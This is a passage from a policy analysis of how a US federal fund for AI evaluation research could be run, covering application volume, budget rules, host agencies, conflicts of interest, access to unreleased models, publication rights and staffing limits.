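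The objection is much stronger in narrow fields. The Institute for Progress writes that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people work on technical AI verification. Many of them would want to apply to the fund, and others presumably work for the companies whose systems they would help to check. The fund could recruit reviewers abroad or from neighbouring fields such as hardware security, but these reviewers might miss faults that a specialist would notice. Paying more would help only a little, because the assumed fee of $250 an hour already roughly matches the pay of a median software engineer at a leading AI company, which Salvador and colleagues put at over $500,000 a year.

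### Where it could stall

The most likely problem in the first month is too many applications. UK AISI's Alignment Project attracted more than 800 in six weeks. If 800 white papers arrived by 15 April, the three managers would each need more than four weeks of full-time reading, but the schedule allows only 15 days. They could borrow readers from other agencies for the first round. They could also carry unread papers over to May, as long as they told applicants.

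The next risk is that signing takes longer than the 33 days planned after the winners are chosen. In GAO's SBIR figures, NIST took 17 days over this step and DARPA took 133. DARPA's pace would move the first signatures from 14 July to 22 October. A model agreement helps only if the agency refuses to renegotiate it whenever a university's lawyers ask. Grants, unlike contracts, would also have to go through the political review.

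Budget law could do more damage than either. If Congress provided one-year money that expired on 30 September 2027, the agency could sign awards only from the July, August and September rounds. It would make about ten awards totalling $4 million and lose the other $12 million of its award budget. The programme therefore needs money that stays available for at least two years. It should also release about $1.3 million a month for awards and carry forward what it doesn't spend, so that a good proposal in March 2028 has the same chance as one in April 2027.

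Nobody can build a research group on one-year awards. At the Institute for Progress's staff costs, $400,000 pays for little more than one person for a year. A university can't promise a doctoral student several years of support, and an engineer at an AI company may not resign for a 12-month job.

The fund could address this by offering renewals. A team would apply after eight months, using its early results, and learn the outcome before its money ran out. If half of all projects received a second year at the same cost, the budget would cover about 27 new awards and 13 renewals a year, instead of 40 new awards. But two years is still short for a research group, and renewals favour teams already in the programme. The fund might do better to treat its awards as trials and arrange for another agency to offer longer grants to the best teams.

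### Who should run it

The same design would work differently in each of four homes.

| Host | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Its staff know which tests the government lacks, and it has agreements to test unreleased models | It is small and has no permanent head |
| DARPA | It has OT powers, model agreements and long experience of short calls | Its prototypes need a defence purpose |
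| NSF | It has a large network of academic reviewers | Its usual goal is to answer within six months |
| A nonprofit under agreement with an agency | It can hire without federal pay limits | It charges a fee and has to win its own agreement first |

CAISI understands the research problem best, but the programme would be too large for it. The $20 million is all the House bill would authorise for the center, and six more staff would be a large addition to the 20 to 30 whom Salvador and colleagues counted there. If CAISI assigned existing employees instead, it would have fewer people to run its tests.

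DARPA could start sooner because its Defense Sciences Office already accepts ideas year-round. NSF would suit measurement theory, and its technology directorate can sign OTs, but the average award would exceed the $300,000 limit on its quick EAGER grants. The White House's science adviser also told Congress that overall federal research funding will decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), so a new programme might have to take money from an existing one.

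A nonprofit intermediary could be a company like Riverside Research, which manages AI Forge's competition, or a new foundation. The EPIC Act, a bill supported by the Institute for Progress, would create a NIST Foundation that could accept money from industry and philanthropists. An intermediary could pay market salaries and sign awards without putting each one through a federal contracting office. An 8% fee, for example, would come to $1.6 million, as much as four awards, although the intermediary would replace some of the six federal staff. The government would also have to hold a competition to choose the intermediary, which could take longer than the first two rounds of awards.

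The quickest way to start may be to add a second track to AI Forge, where DARPA, NSF and CAISI already work together and a manager is in place. The agencies would have to accept proposals every month, relax the limit of one abstract per university, and let nonprofits and start-ups lead projects. CAISI could choose the evaluation problems without having to process the awards.

Moving the fund from CAISI to DARPA or NSF would not remove it from politics, since both also answer to the president. Critics of the current arrangement fear that the White House could have CAISI's findings altered or muted to favour the industry, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. A fund can make interference easier to see by publishing its criteria, relying on outside reviewers and making the agency explain in writing whenever it overrules them. But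 a government could still stop the fund from opening new rounds.

A law would give the fund more stability, but Congress can restrict topics too. Salvador and colleagues want Congress to bar CAISI from work related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and they object to an earlier plan for CAISI to test models for discrimination. Depending on the wording, such a ban could rule out research on whether an AI system treats groups of people differently. An intermediary with a multi-year agreement and money already committed would probably have the most freedom, at least until the agreement came up for renewal.

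### Access to models and freedom to publish

Evaluators often need something from the companies they evaluate, such as early access to a model, free computing or consulting work. A company that dislikes a critical report can decline to work with the evaluators again. The fund could make applicants disclose these ties and bar a team from testing any company that had recently supplied more than, say, 10% of its income. The income limit wouldn't address dependence on access, and it could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators.

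Researchers could avoid much of the dependence by developing their methods on open-weight models. CAISI's staff would then run the finished tests on unreleased models under the center's own agreements. But the Institute for Progress estimates that open-weight models trail the best models by about eight months, and METR's estimates imply that the time horizon grows 2.4 to 4.7 times in that period. A test that barely challenges an open-weight model could therefore be too easy for the model CAISI most wants to examine, so teams would have to include much harder tasks than they could properly try out.

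The U.S. Senate bill would make this division of labour almost compulsory. Only the company and CAISI could see material the company supplied and marked confidential. An outside team could write a test but might never see the full record of how a confidential model behaved on it, which would be a serious handicap if a mistake shows up only in an agent's individual steps. A researcher could perhaps work temporarily inside CAISI. The bill would require annual audits of who pays such temporary staff, a sensible protection against companies placing their own people there.

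CAISI may have its own conflicts of interest. The Institute for Progress suggests that CAISI sign contracts with AI companies to support safety work, for instance by subsidising computing for their alignment teams. Salvador and colleagues want it to help industry "win the AI race" as well as evaluate models. Helping companies in either way could give officials a reason to avoid embarrassing them, so CAISI's staff should not have the final say on funding for studies critical of AI companies.

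The confidentiality rules would also limit publication. Under the Senate bill, the center's parent could release combined results with identifying details removed. But there are only a few leading developers, and a statement that "two of five models failed" does not identify the two, which is what a customer most needs to know. The fund could instead include a right to publish in every agreement. The government and the developer might get 30 days to request removal of dangerous details or trade secrets before the team could publish.

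This clause would work well for research on public models but less well for unreleased ones, because developers grant access voluntarily and can refuse to work with any team that insists on publishing. Some results, such as a working technique for getting a model to help with a biological weapon, should stay secret regardless of access. For those, the fund could publish a description of the research method and have a second team confirm the findings privately.

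### Is speed really the bottleneck?

Many supporters of CAISI would say, largely correctly, that its award procedures hardly matter at present because it has almost nothing to award. If CAISI spent a tenth of its $10 million budget on outside research, it could make two or three awards of $400,000. Signing them three months earlier would help only those teams, while the $20 million programme would support 40.

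Staffing is another limit. Salvador and colleagues give the maximum salary on the main federal pay scale as $195,200, less than half of what they report for that median engineer. Pay can go higher in special cases, but bonuses and awards normally can't lift the total above $250,600. The Institute for Progress thinks a fully equipped CAISI would need 184 people, at least six times as many as it has. An outside fund partly avoids this problem because universities and nonprofits set their own salaries, but it still needs a few federal employees who can tell good evaluation research from bad.

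Better research may also change nothing if officials ignore it. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department blocked it, but that the results had little influence on the decision. No type of award can force a company to provide a model, either. A team that signs its agreement in 90 days gains little from the fast award if it then waits six months for access.

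Money and legal authority don't produce research on their own. The Army's listing for AI research stayed empty for more than a year despite its broad powers. AI Forge reportedly has twice the budget of the illustrative programme, yet its portal still showed no awards in late November. CAISI needs more money first, whereas quicker and more predictable awards could help at DARPA now.
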